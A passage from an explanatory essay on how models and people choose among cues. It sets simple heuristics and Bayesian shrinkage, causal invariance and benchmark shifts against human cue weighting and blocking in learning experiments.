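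Gigerenzer and Brighton tested this explanation with a "greedy" version of take-the-best, which accounts for overlap by ranking each cue on how well it decides the pairs left undecided by the cues above it. The greedy version fitted the training data better but predicted new cities worse, about as badly as the flexible methods. Ignoring overlap doesn't always help, though, because the greedy version did better on one artificial dataset where the cues were uncorrelated. Variance accounted for nearly all of the difference, whichever version did better.

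Even a rule that uses a single cue can work well. Experienced retail managers often treat customers as inactive if they haven't bought anything for nine months. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015) note that this rule probably has high bias but requires estimating only one number. When researchers tested it, it identified inactive customers more accurately than a much more complex statistical model.

The argument is weaker for modern neural networks, because their variance does not have to keep rising as they get larger. In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, Dubova, Chandramouli, Gigerenzer and colleagues (2025) discuss *double descent*, in which prediction error first rises as a model gets more parameters and then falls again. In their example, polynomials of degree 3 and degree 1,000 both predict well, while one of degree 20 predicts badly. They say it is still unclear how well such large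 models do in entirely new settings.

Dubova and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of simplicity. A model can have few components, such as input variables, or it can have little flexibility to fit different patterns. Take-the-best is simple in both ways. A bird classifier that relies only on the background uses one cue, but it has millions of adjustable weights and is extremely flexible. Its reliance on one cue may do little to reduce variance, so the defence of take-the-best doesn't automatically apply to it.

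### New samples from the same source

In all the contests with regression, the test cases came from the same source as the training cases. Parpart and colleagues, for example, took their training and test pairs from the same 22 houses. The contests therefore show that using few cues can help when data are scarce, but not what happens when a cue stops predicting prices. The calculation with w and σ has the same limit, because it assumes that the cue's true weight doesn't change.

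A study of investment comes closer to testing a simple rule under changed conditions. Researchers compared 14 methods for choosing an optimal portfolio with 1/N, a rule that divides the money equally among the N options. Each optimising method used ten years of stock data to choose a portfolio for the following month, and the researchers repeated this, moving the window forward a month each time. Across seven investment problems, none of the 14 methods consistently earned better returns than 1/N. Markets change from month to month, so this is some evidence that a simple rule can cope with change.

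But 1/N uses every option, just as tallying uses every cue, and both ignore only differences in weight. Take-the-best decides each case by one cue. "Ignoring information" can therefore mean ignoring weights or ignoring cues, and the first leaves much more redundancy. Tallying is the majority vote from the earlier three-cue example, which still scored 90% after one cue turned to noise. The investment study supports dividing money across all the options, which is closer to the policy that follows from the fragility argument.

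Gigerenzer and Brighton also report that take-the-best does particularly well when cues are highly correlated. A second cue then adds little to the first, so comparing strategies on familiar data can make the second cue look useless even though it would be a valuable backup if the data shifted.

### The Bayesian reply

Parpart and colleagues accept that take-the-best and tallying often beat regression, but they reject the conclusion that it is best to ignore information. They start from ridge regression, which chooses the weights w that minimise

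‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖².

The first term is the squared error on the training data, and the second is a penalty for large weights. If θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. A larger θ pulls the weights towards zero. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a *prior*, a belief, held before seeing the data, that the weights are probably small. A larger θ makes the prior stronger.

In the first model, the direction of each cue is assumed to be known, such as that a larger house doesn't sell for less. As the prior gets stronger, all the weights shrink but become more equal relative to one another. Only the relative weights matter for choosing between two options, so in the limit the model is tallying. A second model penalises only the information in the data about overlap between cues. With a suitable decision rule, its limit is take-the-best. Both rules are therefore limits of Bayesian regression under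 an infinitely strong prior, and at that limit no amount of data can make them use the information they ignore.

A range of models lies between ordinary regression and these limits, reducing the influence of some information without discarding it. Parpart and colleagues tested the range on the same 20 datasets. An intermediate model did best on every one, whatever the size of the training set. They also found that ordinary regression beat tallying when both had the correct direction of each cue, so some of regression's disadvantage in the earlier comparisons must have come from getting directions wrong.

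The single-cue example shows why a compromise can win. Multiply the estimated weight by a fraction c, so that the error becomes

(1 − c)²w² + c²σ²/n.

With w = 0.2, σ = 1 and n = 25, dropping the cue (c = 0) and keeping it in full (c = 1) both give an error of 0.04. Halving its weight (c = 0.5) gives 0.02. For any nonzero w and any finite sample of noisy data, some value of c between 0 and 1 gives a lower error than either dropping the cue or keeping it in full.

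This is a strong reply, but the best fraction depends on w, which the forecaster doesn't know. Parpart and colleagues found the best prior by comparing accuracy on the test pairs across many prior strengths. A forecaster who had to choose the strength in advance might do less well, and a fixed rule doesn't require that choice.

The reply also matters for fragility, because a cue with a small weight is still available if the main one disappears, as in the earlier linear example. If Parpart and colleagues are right, a learner can keep some backup and still get most of the benefit of simplicity.

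### The cost of a cue in bits

Tests of rules for comparing cities don't show which cues a neural network will ignore. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) gives a general reason why a bias towards simple functions helps networks. The number of functions grows as 2 to the power K, where K is a function's complexity, roughly the length in bits of its shortest description. A learner without this bias would mostly find complicated functions that happen to fit the training data. According to the paper, networks favour simple functions by a factor of roughly 2 to the power −K, which can cancel this growth, but too strong a bias would make complex functions hard to find.

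Marty and colleagues apply a similar idea to the choice between cues. They treat learning as compression. Suppose one person wants to send the labels of N training pictures to another person who already has the pictures. The sender can first describe a model that predicts the labels, then send corrections for whatever the model gets wrong or is unsure about. The best model is the one with the lowest total cost:

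total cost = bits to describe the model + N × excess bits per example.

The excess is how many more bits per label the model needs than a perfect model would. The sender sends the model's description once and corrections for every example, so a more complicated model shortens the total message only if there are enough examples.

Suppose there are three candidate models, with invented figures. A shortcut model takes 100 bits to describe, plus 0.30 excess bits per example. A robust model, which uses only cues that keep working elsewhere, takes 1,000 bits plus 0.10 per example. A model that uses every cue takes 5,000 bits plus 0.02 per example. The table gives the total bits for each model, with the lowest in each row in bold.

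| Training examples | Shortcut | Robust | Every cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **400** | 1,100 | 5,020 |
| 10,000 | 3,100 | **2,000** | 5,200 |
| 100,000 | 30,100 | 11,000 | **7,000** |

The robust model takes 900 more bits to describe than the shortcut model but saves 0.20 bits per example, so its total description is shorter once N exceeds 4,500. The model that uses every cue takes another 4,000 bits and saves a further 0.08 bits per example, so its total is shorter than the robust model's once N exceeds 50,000. The learner therefore becomes more robust when the data grows past 4,500 examples, and loses that robustness when it grows past 50,000.

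If the model that uses every cue took only 1,300 bits to describe, it would overtake the shortcut at about N = 4,290, before the robust model could, and there would be no N at which the robust model was preferred.

### Coloured digits and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested the theory with small images of handwritten digits. The task was to say whether each digit was below 5.

In the first experiment, the digit always indicated the right answer, while its colour, red or green, did so 75% of the time. Colour is easier to learn than the digit. As the theory predicts, networks trained on few examples relied mainly on colour, and those trained on more examples relied on the digit.

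In the second experiment, the researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so the digit predicted the label correctly only 85% of the time. Half the pictures came from one environment, where red meant "5 or more", and half from another, where it meant the opposite, so colour was useless by itself. But a pattern in the last column of pixels, which they call a watermark, showed which environment a picture came from. A network that recognised the watermark could use the colour to predict every label correctly, but it first had to learn 100 arbitrary patterns, 50 for each environment. Networks relied on the digit most at intermediate amounts of data, and with more data they relied on the watermark instead.

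The theory also predicts when the switch happens. To measure how much information it takes to describe a model, the researchers trained networks on data in which only one kind of cue was informative, and added up the extra prediction error before the networks had learned that cue. By this measure, a simple cue is one that a network learns from few examples. Across many versions of the two experiments, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. Networks switched to the digit earlier when colour was made less reliable, and switched to the watermark later when watermark patterns were added.

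This definition of a simple cue avoids the circularity from the previous section, because the researchers measured how quickly networks learned each cue separately before predicting which one the networks would rely on when the cues appeared together. The main limitation is that they used small networks and toy pictures, and each candidate model relied on a separate set of cues. The theory therefore predicts abrupt switches, but the networks shifted gradually and used a mixture of cues in between. Marty and colleagues expect real tasks, with many overlapping and partly reliable cues, to be messier.

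They suggest that limiting the amount of training data could sometimes make a model more robust. This would be hard to put into practice, since a developer would have to test on data from other conditions to find the range of training set sizes where it works. They also suggest that pretraining on varied data shortens the description of the robust model, so that a network can reach it with fewer examples. Pretraining could just as well shorten the description of the model that uses every cue, in which case the range might shift without getting wider.

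### How much simplicity is best

If simplicity helps in some conditions and hurts in others, the best amount should differ between tasks. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, tested this by changing the activation function, the formula that each unit in a network applies to its input. The standard choice, ReLU, contributes to simplicity bias. They searched for functions that gave better accuracy on held-out data, using a second training process. For ordinary image classification, the search found almost nothing better than ReLU. On 16 tabular datasets, networks with ReLU generally did worse than decision trees, and the new functions closed the gap by helping the networks learn more complex patterns. The best level of complexity varied between datasets.

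They also trained networks on digits joined to photographs. Networks with ReLU ignored the photographs, as Shah and colleagues' networks had. Networks with an activation function tuned for photographs began to use them, but with enough training went back to relying mainly on the digits. Tuning the function required validation pictures in which only the photograph predicted the label, so the researchers had to know in advance which cue they wanted the networks to use.

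Chang and colleagues found similar differences between tasks in CLIP, the larger models from the end of the previous section. They strengthened simplicity bias in one version by making its activation function smoother. The table gives that version's accuracy after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer test set for the same task, and PGD is one way of altering pictures to fool a model.

| Test | Original | Slightly smoother | Smoother | Smoothest |
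|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 90.2% | 90.9% | 91.4% | **92.3%** |
| Corrupted images, average of nine types | 79.7% | 79.5% | **81.3%** | 78.6% |
| Adversarial attack (PGD) | **41.2%** | 40.7% | 28.1% | 26.6% |

The change that added two points on the new test set lowered the score under attack by almost 15. The best setting also depended on the model. On the wildlife photographs in iWildCam, two models of an older design had their best average scores with a slightly stronger bias, and a transformer with a slightly weaker one. These averages include photographs like those used in training, which account for the whole gain of the model in the table. Its score on the shifted photographs fell from 27.4 to 27.0.

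Chang and colleagues measure simplicity by comparing a model's sensitivity to broad, gradual variation in an image with its sensitivity to fine detail. A model could be simple in this sense and still use many cues, so their results are weak evidence about how many cues a model should use. They do suggest that no single strength of simplicity bias is best for every kind of shift.

A preference for simplicity keeps a model from using cues that are hard to learn. In experiments by Marty and colleagues, it kept networks from using the digit when data were scarce and from using the watermark when data were more plentiful. The same preference made the networks less robust in the first case and more robust in the second.

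## The case that the stability of cues matters, not their number

In the coloured-digit experiments, a network was robust if it relied on the digit and fragile if it relied on colour. Each is a single cue, so counting cues would not have separated the robust networks from the fragile ones. Researchers in causal inference argue more generally that a model should use stable cues, even if that leaves only one.

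### Why direct causes should be stable

Take an invented farm. The water a field gets (X) affects its yield (Y), and the yield affects how many trucks the farmer hires at harvest (Z). Both X and Z help to predict the yield. In a region with bigger trucks, the same harvest fills fewer of them, so a model that learned to rely on trucks goes wrong. Water still does the same for the crop. The general claim, called *invariance*, is that the probability of the answer, given all its direct causes, is the same in every environment e:

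Pₑ(Y | direct causes of Y) = P(Y | direct causes of Y).

This requires that a change of environment can alter the cues but not the process that turns the direct causes into the answer, an assumption that Godon, Bauvin and colleagues (2023) state in *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines*.

Invariance leads to a guarantee about the worst case. Suppose Y = aX + ε, where ε is noise with variance σ², and a model predicts uX + cZ. Someone then sets X and Z to any values they like but leaves the growth of the crop alone. The model's average squared error is

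((a − u)X − cZ)² + σ².

Unless u = a and c = 0, some choice of X and Z makes this error arbitrarily large. A model that uses only the direct cause, with its true weight, always has an error of σ², so it is the *minimax* choice, the one with the smallest worst-case error.

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) set out what the guarantee assumes. First, the model's inputs must include all the direct causes. If poor soil lowers the yield and also leads farmers to water more, a model without soil data will get the effect of water wrong. Second, the guarantee covers arbitrarily large changes to the cues. If the trucks in the new region are only slightly bigger, a model that counts them may still do better. Third, the process that produces the answer must stay the same, and it often doesn't. For example, smaller classes may have improved teaching outcomes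 in Tennessee but did much less in California.

The rule also can't apply directly to the bird classifier, because a bird's plumage is an effect of its species, and a model limited to direct causes would have to ignore plumage. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about predicting an illness from its symptoms. So the broader claim is about stable cues, and looking for direct causes is one way to find them.

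### A test on sixteen tasks

Nastl and Hardt tested whether a small set of causal cues, chosen by people, holds up better in new conditions than the full set of available cues. They used 16 classification tasks based on tables of personal data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They divided each table into domains, such as regions or schools, and trained models on some of them. They then tested the models on new cases from those domains and on one held-out domain, which was New England for the income task and people without a high school diploma for the unemployment task.

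They sorted the cues using published research, government sources and a medical practitioner's advice. They called a cue "causal" if it almost certainly affected the answer and it was hard to argue that the answer affected the cue. The "arguably causal" set also included cues that plausibly but not certainly affected the answer, and cues where the influence might run both ways. "Anti-causal" cues were ones the answer almost certainly affected.

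In the diabetes task, four of the 25 cues were causal: sex, education, marital status and past smoking. The arguably causal set added 13 more, including obesity, which raises the risk of diabetes but can also result from it, since insulin treatment can cause weight gain. The six anti-causal cues included high blood pressure, strokes and health insurance, which people with diabetes have more reason to buy because treatment is expensive.

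For each set of cues, Nastl and Hardt trained 12 kinds of model, or 23 if there were enough training domains to use methods that compare domains. These included neural networks, ensembles of decision trees, and methods designed for distribution shift. They tried 50 settings for each kind and kept the one that did best on held-back data from the training domains. The main results came from about 42,000 models.

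Models with all the cues were the most accurate on every task, within the margin of error, in both the training domains and the new one. The arguably causal set also did better than the smaller causal set on every task. On seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly more between domains with causal cues than with all cues. The drop was smaller with causal cues only for hospital mortality, where the causal models predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

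The table gives approximate accuracy ranges for two of the tasks. Each range covers the three sets of cues and a constant guess, with the models that had all the cues at the top of the range. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so a constant guess scores 50%.

| | Income | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| All cues | 23 | 25 |
| Arguably causal cues | 15 | 17 |
| Causal cues | 4 | 4 |
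| Accuracy, training domains | 70–80% | 87–88% |
| Accuracy, new domain | 60–80% | 82.5–83.5% |
| Balanced accuracy, new domain | 50–80% | 50–56% |

The choice of cues mattered a lot for predicting income but barely mattered for predicting diabetes. Most people don't have diabetes, and no set of cues did much better than guessing that nobody has it.

These results count against picking a few causal cues by hand, but they are weaker evidence about how many cues a model needs. The causal sets were often insufficient even in the training domains. On seven tasks, models that used them did little more than predict the more common answer. The study therefore compares small, weak sets with large, strong ones, rather than models that are equally accurate in training but use different numbers of cues. Also, a model given 25 cues may rely on only a few.

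Another experiment by Nastl and Hardt comes closer to testing the number of cues. For 14 of the tasks, they trained models on 500 random subsets of the cues. Models trained on a subset did significantly better than those trained on the full set in only one task, which was to predict whether a student would answer a question correctly. All the subsets that did better left out the cue for the skill the question tested, such as rounding. That skill clearly affects whether a student answers correctly, so the one cue worth dropping was a cause of the outcome being predicted.

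Nastl and Hardt don't explain this result, but they note that the mix of skills differed greatly between the training schools and the new ones. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) lists the assumption that the training data cover the full range of the causes, which may not have held here. Even a perfectly stable relation doesn't help a model with a skill missing from its training data.

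Adding the anti-causal cues to the causal sets improved accuracy in the new domain on all five tasks that had such cues. This was surprising because models that used only the anti-causal cues did no better than a constant guess in the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new one.

Nastl and Hardt also tried training methods that search for invariant relations automatically. On the eight tasks with enough training domains, none of these methods did better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal cues. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) had reported a similar result for images in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, where carefully tuned ordinary training matched methods designed to generalize to new domains across seven datasets.

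### Unstable causes and stable correlates

Machlanski and colleagues reply that the causal cues in this study were not stable. They looked at three tasks in which models with all the cues had the biggest lead: income, public health coverage and voting. Many of the cues whose relation to the answer changed most between domains were ones that Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal or arguably causal, including race and place of birth in the income task. For many of the other cues, the relation barely changed. The models with all the cues therefore had more stable evidence, so it is unsurprising that they did better. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either some of the causal labels were wrong or unobserved causes were interfering.

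Nastl and Hardt's evidence covers one cue at a time, but invariance is a property of all the direct causes together. One cause's relation to the answer can change because another cause has changed, so a large shift in a single cue doesn't prove that it was mislabelled as a cause. But Nastl and Hardt consulted the research literature and still chose many unstable cues. This doesn't undermine the advice to use stable cues, but it makes that advice harder to follow by picking out causes.

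Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, blame *hidden confounders*, unobserved variables that affect both a cue and the answer. Suppose the answer Y rises by 1 for each unit of a cue X within each of two states, but a hidden difference between the states puts typical values at X = 2 and Y = 10 in the first and X = 6 and Y = 6 in the second. A line through the pooled data slopes downward, an effect known as Simpson's paradox, so a model given only X learns the wrong direction.

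In a simulation of this kind, Reddy and colleagues found that several methods designed for distribution shift also learned the wrong direction. Adding summary statistics for each environment, such as the average of X, recovered the right one. Adding another cue that was informative about the hidden variable improved the predictions further.

This may explain why some of the cues helped in the 16 tasks. When Nastl and Hardt removed non-causal cues one at a time, they found that state and year helped to predict public health coverage, and that the hospital helped to predict sepsis. They suggest that state and year carry information about economic conditions, and that different hospitals serve groups with different risks. So a non-causal cue can help by making the other cues easier to interpret. A set of cues can be stable even when no single cue in it is, so the number of cues still matters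 somewhat.

### How far a cue has to shift

Machlanski and colleagues use a small simulation to show when causal cues do win. They generated data from

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal cue, r is a list of non-causal cues, b is a list of fixed weights and the noise has a variance of 1. The number s controls how the non-causal cues relate to the answer. They trained one linear model on x alone and another on all the cues, with s = 1. When they tested the models at s = 1, the model with all the cues did better. At s = −1, the model with only the causal cue did better.

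The reversal is easy to work out if x and r are independent with averages of zero, and there is plenty of training data. Let B be the variance of b·r. The model with all the cues learns to predict ax + b·r, and the other learns to predict ax. Their average squared errors are then

all cues: (1 − s)²B + 1
causal cue only: s²B + 1.

With B = 1, this gives:

| s in the test data | All cues | Causal cue only |
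|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | **1** | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 (cues become useless) | 2 | **1** |
| −1 (cues reverse) | 5 | **2** |

The two errors are equal at s = 0.5, whatever the value of B. The non-causal cues can therefore lose up to half of their strength before the model would be better off without them. (Read literally, the equation makes r look like a cause whose effect changes, but it is meant to describe a correlation.)

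A model could also give the non-causal cues partial weight. If it predicts ax + c(b·r), its error is (s − c)²B + 1. Suppose the developer knows only that s will stay between some lower limit L and 1. The safest weight, which minimizes the worst-case error, is then the midpoint, c = (1 + L)/2. If L is 0.5, the safest weight is 0.75. It falls to zero only if L is −1, meaning the cues could reverse completely. How much weight to give an unstable cue therefore depends on how large a shift the developer expects.

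### Benchmarks that are too mild

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the shifts in most standard tests are too mild to penalise models that rely on unstable cues. Their evidence is *accuracy on the line*, a pattern in which models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on shifted data.

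The formula with c shows why this pattern is a warning sign. Raising c towards 1 always lowers the error on the training distribution. If s is 0.8 in the new domain, raising c also lowers the error there until c reaches 0.8, so most improvements in training carry over. If s is zero or negative, every increase in c from zero upwards raises the error there. So if models that do better in training also do better after the shift, the benchmark probably hasn't changed the unstable cues enough to matter.

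Salaudeen and colleagues derive the conditions under which a shift can reveal reliance on unstable cues, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they examined still showed accuracy on the line. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an account of the work, gives a medical example of the kind of reliance such datasets can fail to reveal. In one collection of chest X-rays, images of collapsed lungs often showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. A model that relied on the tube could miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

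Average scores can also hide failures. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that widely used benchmarks contain subsets of shifted examples on which the usual positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy doesn't hold. These subsets came from a method designed to find them, so they don't show how often a deployed model would meet such examples. But the examples in a subset had something meaningful in common, so the method is less likely to have just collected random errors.

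*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) counts a benchmark as valid only if ordinary training fails on it. That makes sense for comparing remedies, because there must be a failure for them to fix. But like the constructed datasets discussed earlier, benchmarks chosen this way can't show how often ordinary training fails in practice.

Nastl and Hardt accept that causal cues can work better under strong shifts, as they did in their own simulations. They disagree with Salaudeen and colleagues about what to assume without evidence of such shifts. Nastl and Hardt think supporters of causal methods should produce real datasets on which these methods succeed. Salaudeen and colleagues think the usual datasets are the wrong place to look, and suggest looking for natural interventions that change many correlations at once, such as a pandemic.

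### Evidence from stronger shifts

Some recent work tests larger changes, though much of it relies on simulated data. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation in which the correlation between one cue and the answer reversed after training. A model that used all the cues had a test error about 18 times its training error, and more training data did not reduce the ratio. The ratio depends on how the simulation is set up. In the model of Machlanski and colleagues, it would be 4B + 1, which is 18 when B is 4.25.

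*CAFE* (2026) describes a system that uses an approximate causal map to construct new cues from the columns of a table. When the researchers perturbed the data, the system's performance fell about a quarter to a third as much as that of the strongest correlation-guided methods. But they designed the perturbations to leave the causal mechanism unchanged, so this test assumes the stability that the causal view depends on. In a more informative test on real data, they moved models from California to Texas and Ohio, and from 2014 to 2018. The system kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its original performance, while one correlation-based method did worse than a model using the raw columns in two of the three shifts. These results support using causal knowledge as a guide, but they don't show that a model should discard every non-causal cue.

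A strong shift is easier to predict when people have a reason to cause it. In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Günlük and colleagues (2026) consider cases such as a bank whose loan applicants change their behaviour to get a better decision. They prove that, under a condition on the noise, a classifier that uses only causal cues has the lowest possible error once applicants have adapted enough. When the condition doesn't hold, the result depends on whether the error caused by the shift is larger than the error added by leaving out useful cues. They tested these predictions only on synthetic data.

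The way people use a model can also change what a cue predicts. Nastl and Hardt describe an attempt to predict which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. In the hospital data, patients with asthma had a relatively low risk of dying because hospitals sent them to intensive care. If hospitals had relied on that pattern to send these patients home, they would have taken away the treatment that kept their risk low.

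In another example, researchers trained models on hospital records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. When the hospital's information system changed in 2008, models that used the raw measurements became much less accurate, but those that used clinical concepts, which experts had defined by grouping related measurements, stayed surprisingly accurate. This is perhaps the best real example here of fewer, more stable cues helping, although it isn't clear that the concepts worked because they were causal.

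### Identifying stable cues in advance

A doctor who knew why the asthma patients had a low risk could have predicted the failure. Without such knowledge, a developer can look for cues whose relation to the answer is the same in every training domain. *Invariant causal prediction* does this by searching for sets of cues such that, once they are known, also knowing which domain a case came from should not help predict the answer.

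Godon and colleagues point out that a general version of the search takes a lot of computation because it has to test every possible set of cues, more than 33 million for 25 cues. They avoid this by assuming that the answer follows from a simple chain of yes-or-no rules, but many tasks don't have that form.

Automatic methods for finding causes did not do well on the 16 tasks either. Nastl and Hardt could run invariant causal prediction on six of them, and it identified causes in only one. Another algorithm listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although it is more plausibly a result. In a preliminary test on 1,000 people, a third algorithm identified being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment.

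A better search would not fully solve the problem, because a cue may be stable in all the training domains and still change in the next one. Vuong and colleagues argue that, with only a few training domains, a developer can't verify the conditions that would guarantee good performance in new domains. In the earlier example, cues A, B and C were equally accurate in training, so no test on the training data could have shown which would later reverse.

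## The case for human cue use as the standard

If the training data can't show which cue will keep working, a developer needs some other reason to prefer one cue to another. Some researchers prefer the cues that people use. They give three main arguments for this, which support slightly different standards.

### Three arguments for copying people

One argument is that people define the task. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, point out that training examples rarely settle how to generalise to new cases, so a learner has to rely on its own leanings, or *inductive biases*. A network that recognises cows by the grass fits every picture it was trained on, and we call this a mistake only because the people who set the task wanted it to recognise the animal. Geirhos and colleagues describe shortcut learning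 as generalising in an unintended direction, and Steinmann and colleagues leave it to people to decide which properties are relevant to a task.

Another argument for using human cue use as the standard is that human perception works in a wide range of conditions. Ernst (2006) attributes this partly to redundancy between the senses. If the estimate from one sense is missing or degraded, another can replace it, and when both are available, the combined estimate can be more reliable than either alone. If this is why people cope with change, a model that used cues as people do might cope too.

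The third argument is about oversight. A doctor who knows that a skin-cancer classifier relies on ink marks can guess that it will fail on lesions nobody has marked. A similar guess about the networks that Carter and colleagues tested on fragments of pictures would be much harder, because people could make little sense of the fragments. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) make the related argument that a model doesn't need words for its internal reasoning but would be harder to audit without them.

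Doctors don't diagnose cancer from ink marks, though. The overseer in this example only needs to recognise the cue, not use it. The second argument has a stronger requirement, because it depends on how people use their cues.

### Weighing cues by reliability

When people perceive size, depth or position, they often combine several cues. Suppose that sight and touch each give an estimate of the same length, and that both are right on average and have independent errors. The weighted average with the smallest error gives each estimate a weight proportional to 1 divided by its variance:

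wᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / (sum of 1/σ² over all the cues).

For example, suppose an object looks 55 mm long and feels 50 mm long. The variance of touch is 16, and the variance of sight is 4 in good light and 64 in poor light.

| | Weight on sight | Weight on touch | Combined estimate | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good light | 0.8 | 0.2 | 54 mm | 3.2 |
| Poor light | 0.2 | 0.8 | 51 mm | 12.8 |

In both cases the combined estimate has a lower variance than the better sense alone, but this depends on the weights. In good light, a plain average of the two estimates would have a variance of 5, which is worse than ignoring touch.

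In 2002, Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested whether people follow this rule. Four observers judged the height of a virtual ridge about 55 mm tall. They saw it in three dimensions on a screen and felt it through devices that pushed back against the finger and thumb. To make sight less reliable, the researchers randomly shifted the depth of the picture's dots.

They first measured the smallest height difference the observers could detect with each sense alone. The threshold for touch was about 8.5% of the ridge's height. The threshold for sight ranged from 4% with no noise to 20% with the most noise. Each threshold is proportional to the standard deviation of that sense's estimates, so the rule predicts a weight on sight of about 0.82 with no noise and 0.15 with the most.

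The researchers then made the seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 mm. The weight observers gave to sight and their thresholds when using both senses were close to the predicted values. The noise level changed unpredictably between trials, so the observers must have adjusted the weights within the one second each ridge was present.

By the same formula, adding touch lowers the threshold only from 4% to 3.6% when sight is clear, but from 20% to 7.8% when sight is noisiest. This is the kind of backup that Ernst describes. A learner that assessed touch only in good conditions might reasonably conclude that it was hardly worth using.

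The rule protects less against a cue that is precise but wrong. None of the four observers noticed that the two heights differed, and their judgements followed the picture when it was clear. Ernst and Banks suggested that people might discount one sense if the conflict were larger. Xie and Alanwar's review describes a version of this, in which people combine two signals to the extent that they believe the signals share a source.

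Later experiments broadly support the rule, with exceptions. In *Cue combination and individual differences during weight judgements*, people judged weight more precisely with sight and touch together than with the better of the two, but less precisely than the rule predicts. Six of the 30 participants did better with a single cue, though measurement noise may explain this. In *Learning new perceptual skills*, participants immediately gave a depth cue less weight when it became noisy. They did so even when the other cue was a sound they had only just learned to associate with depth.

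### Blocking

People and animals can behave quite differently when they are learning what predicts an outcome. The main evidence is blocking, discussed earlier as a parallel to shortcut learning. Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, trained rats to press a bar for food and then taught them that a three-minute signal (a noise, a light or both) ended in an electric shock. Rats that expect a shock press the bar less, so Kamin measured fear by a *suppression ratio*, which is the number of presses during the signal divided by the total during the signal and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.5 means the signal had no effect, and zero means the rat stopped pressing.

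| Signals followed by shock | Ratio when tested with the light alone |
|---|---|
| Noise 16 times, then noise and light together 8 times | 0.45 |
| Noise and light together 8 times | 0.05 |
| Noise 24 times, no light | 0.44 |

The rats in the first row had seen the light before a shock eight times, but they feared it no more than rats that had never seen it during training.

Further tests ruled out Kamin's first suspicion, that these rats had not noticed the light. Among 153 rats that had learned to fear the noise, the median ratio rose from 0.02 to 0.15 the first time the light came on with it. In another test, Kamin left out the shock when the light accompanied the noise, and after a single trial the rats were much less afraid of the combination. So they could detect the light and learn from it when it provided new information, but they learned nothing about it when the noise already predicted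 the shock.

Thorwart and Livesey (2016), in *Three Ways That Non-associative Knowledge May Affect Associative Learning Processes*, describe the usual explanation, which is that learning depends on surprise. On each trial, the strength of every cue present changes in proportion to

λ − ΣV,

where λ is 1 if the shock occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and ΣV is the combined strength of the cues present. If the noise already has a strength of 1, there is no error left for the light to reduce. If both start at zero and are equally easy to learn, each ends up at 0.5. In much the same way, a network learns little about a hard cue once an easy one has made it confident of the right label.

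*Overshadowing*, in which a strong cue prevents learning about a weaker one without any head start, is a closer parallel than blocking to the networks trained on joined pictures, because those networks saw digits and photographs together from the start. *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect* (Seraganian, 2022) describes an experiment in which Kamin paired the light with a much quieter noise. Rats could learn to fear the quiet noise by itself, but those trained on the pair from the start barely responded to it, with a ratio of 0.45. With the original, louder noise, every rat trained on the pair from the start and then tested on each part learned something about both.

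Relying on fewer cues can cause the kind of failure that the fragility argument predicts. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* gives the example of a squirrel that finds fallen fruit by the shape of a tree. When the tree later develops an odour, the squirrel doesn't learn to associate the odour with fruit, because it already has a good cue. If it then smells the tree without seeing it, it doesn't look for fruit.

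Researchers disagree about how reliable blocking is. Seraganian discusses 15 experiments on rats and mice that failed to find it, and argues that their designs could have hidden it. In ten of them, for example, both cues belonged to the same sense, so the animals may have transferred what they had learned from one to the other. In three, even the control animals showed almost no fear of the added cue, which left nothing to block. Seraganian is defending the effect, but these objections to the experiments are reasonable.

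A blocked cue may also keep some influence. In *The fate of redundant cues*, Jones and Pearce (2014) taught rats that cue A led to sugar water, both alone and with cue X. The same rats learned that cue Y led to sugar water when paired with B but not with C. The rats later responded more to X than to Y, although the equation above predicts that X should have almost no strength. Pearce and two other colleagues had already found the same pattern in people. This suggests that a redundant cue can lose much of its influence and still be somewhat useful as a backup.

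### Blocking in people

Experiments on people often use food allergies. In the design that Thorwart and Livesey describe, participants learn that apples give a patient an allergic reaction. They then learn that the patient also reacts to apples with beans and to carrots with dates. Participants usually rate beans as a less likely cause than carrots or dates, although all three preceded a reaction equally often.

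Ongchoco, Castiello and Corlett (2023), in *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations*, ran three experiments of this kind with 600 participants in total. In the second and third, the average allergy estimate was 0.47 for the blocked foods and 0.85 for the comparison foods. In the first, the estimates were much closer, at 0.55 and 0.61. So blocking in people can be strong but is far from complete, since the participants still thought the blocked foods might cause a reaction.

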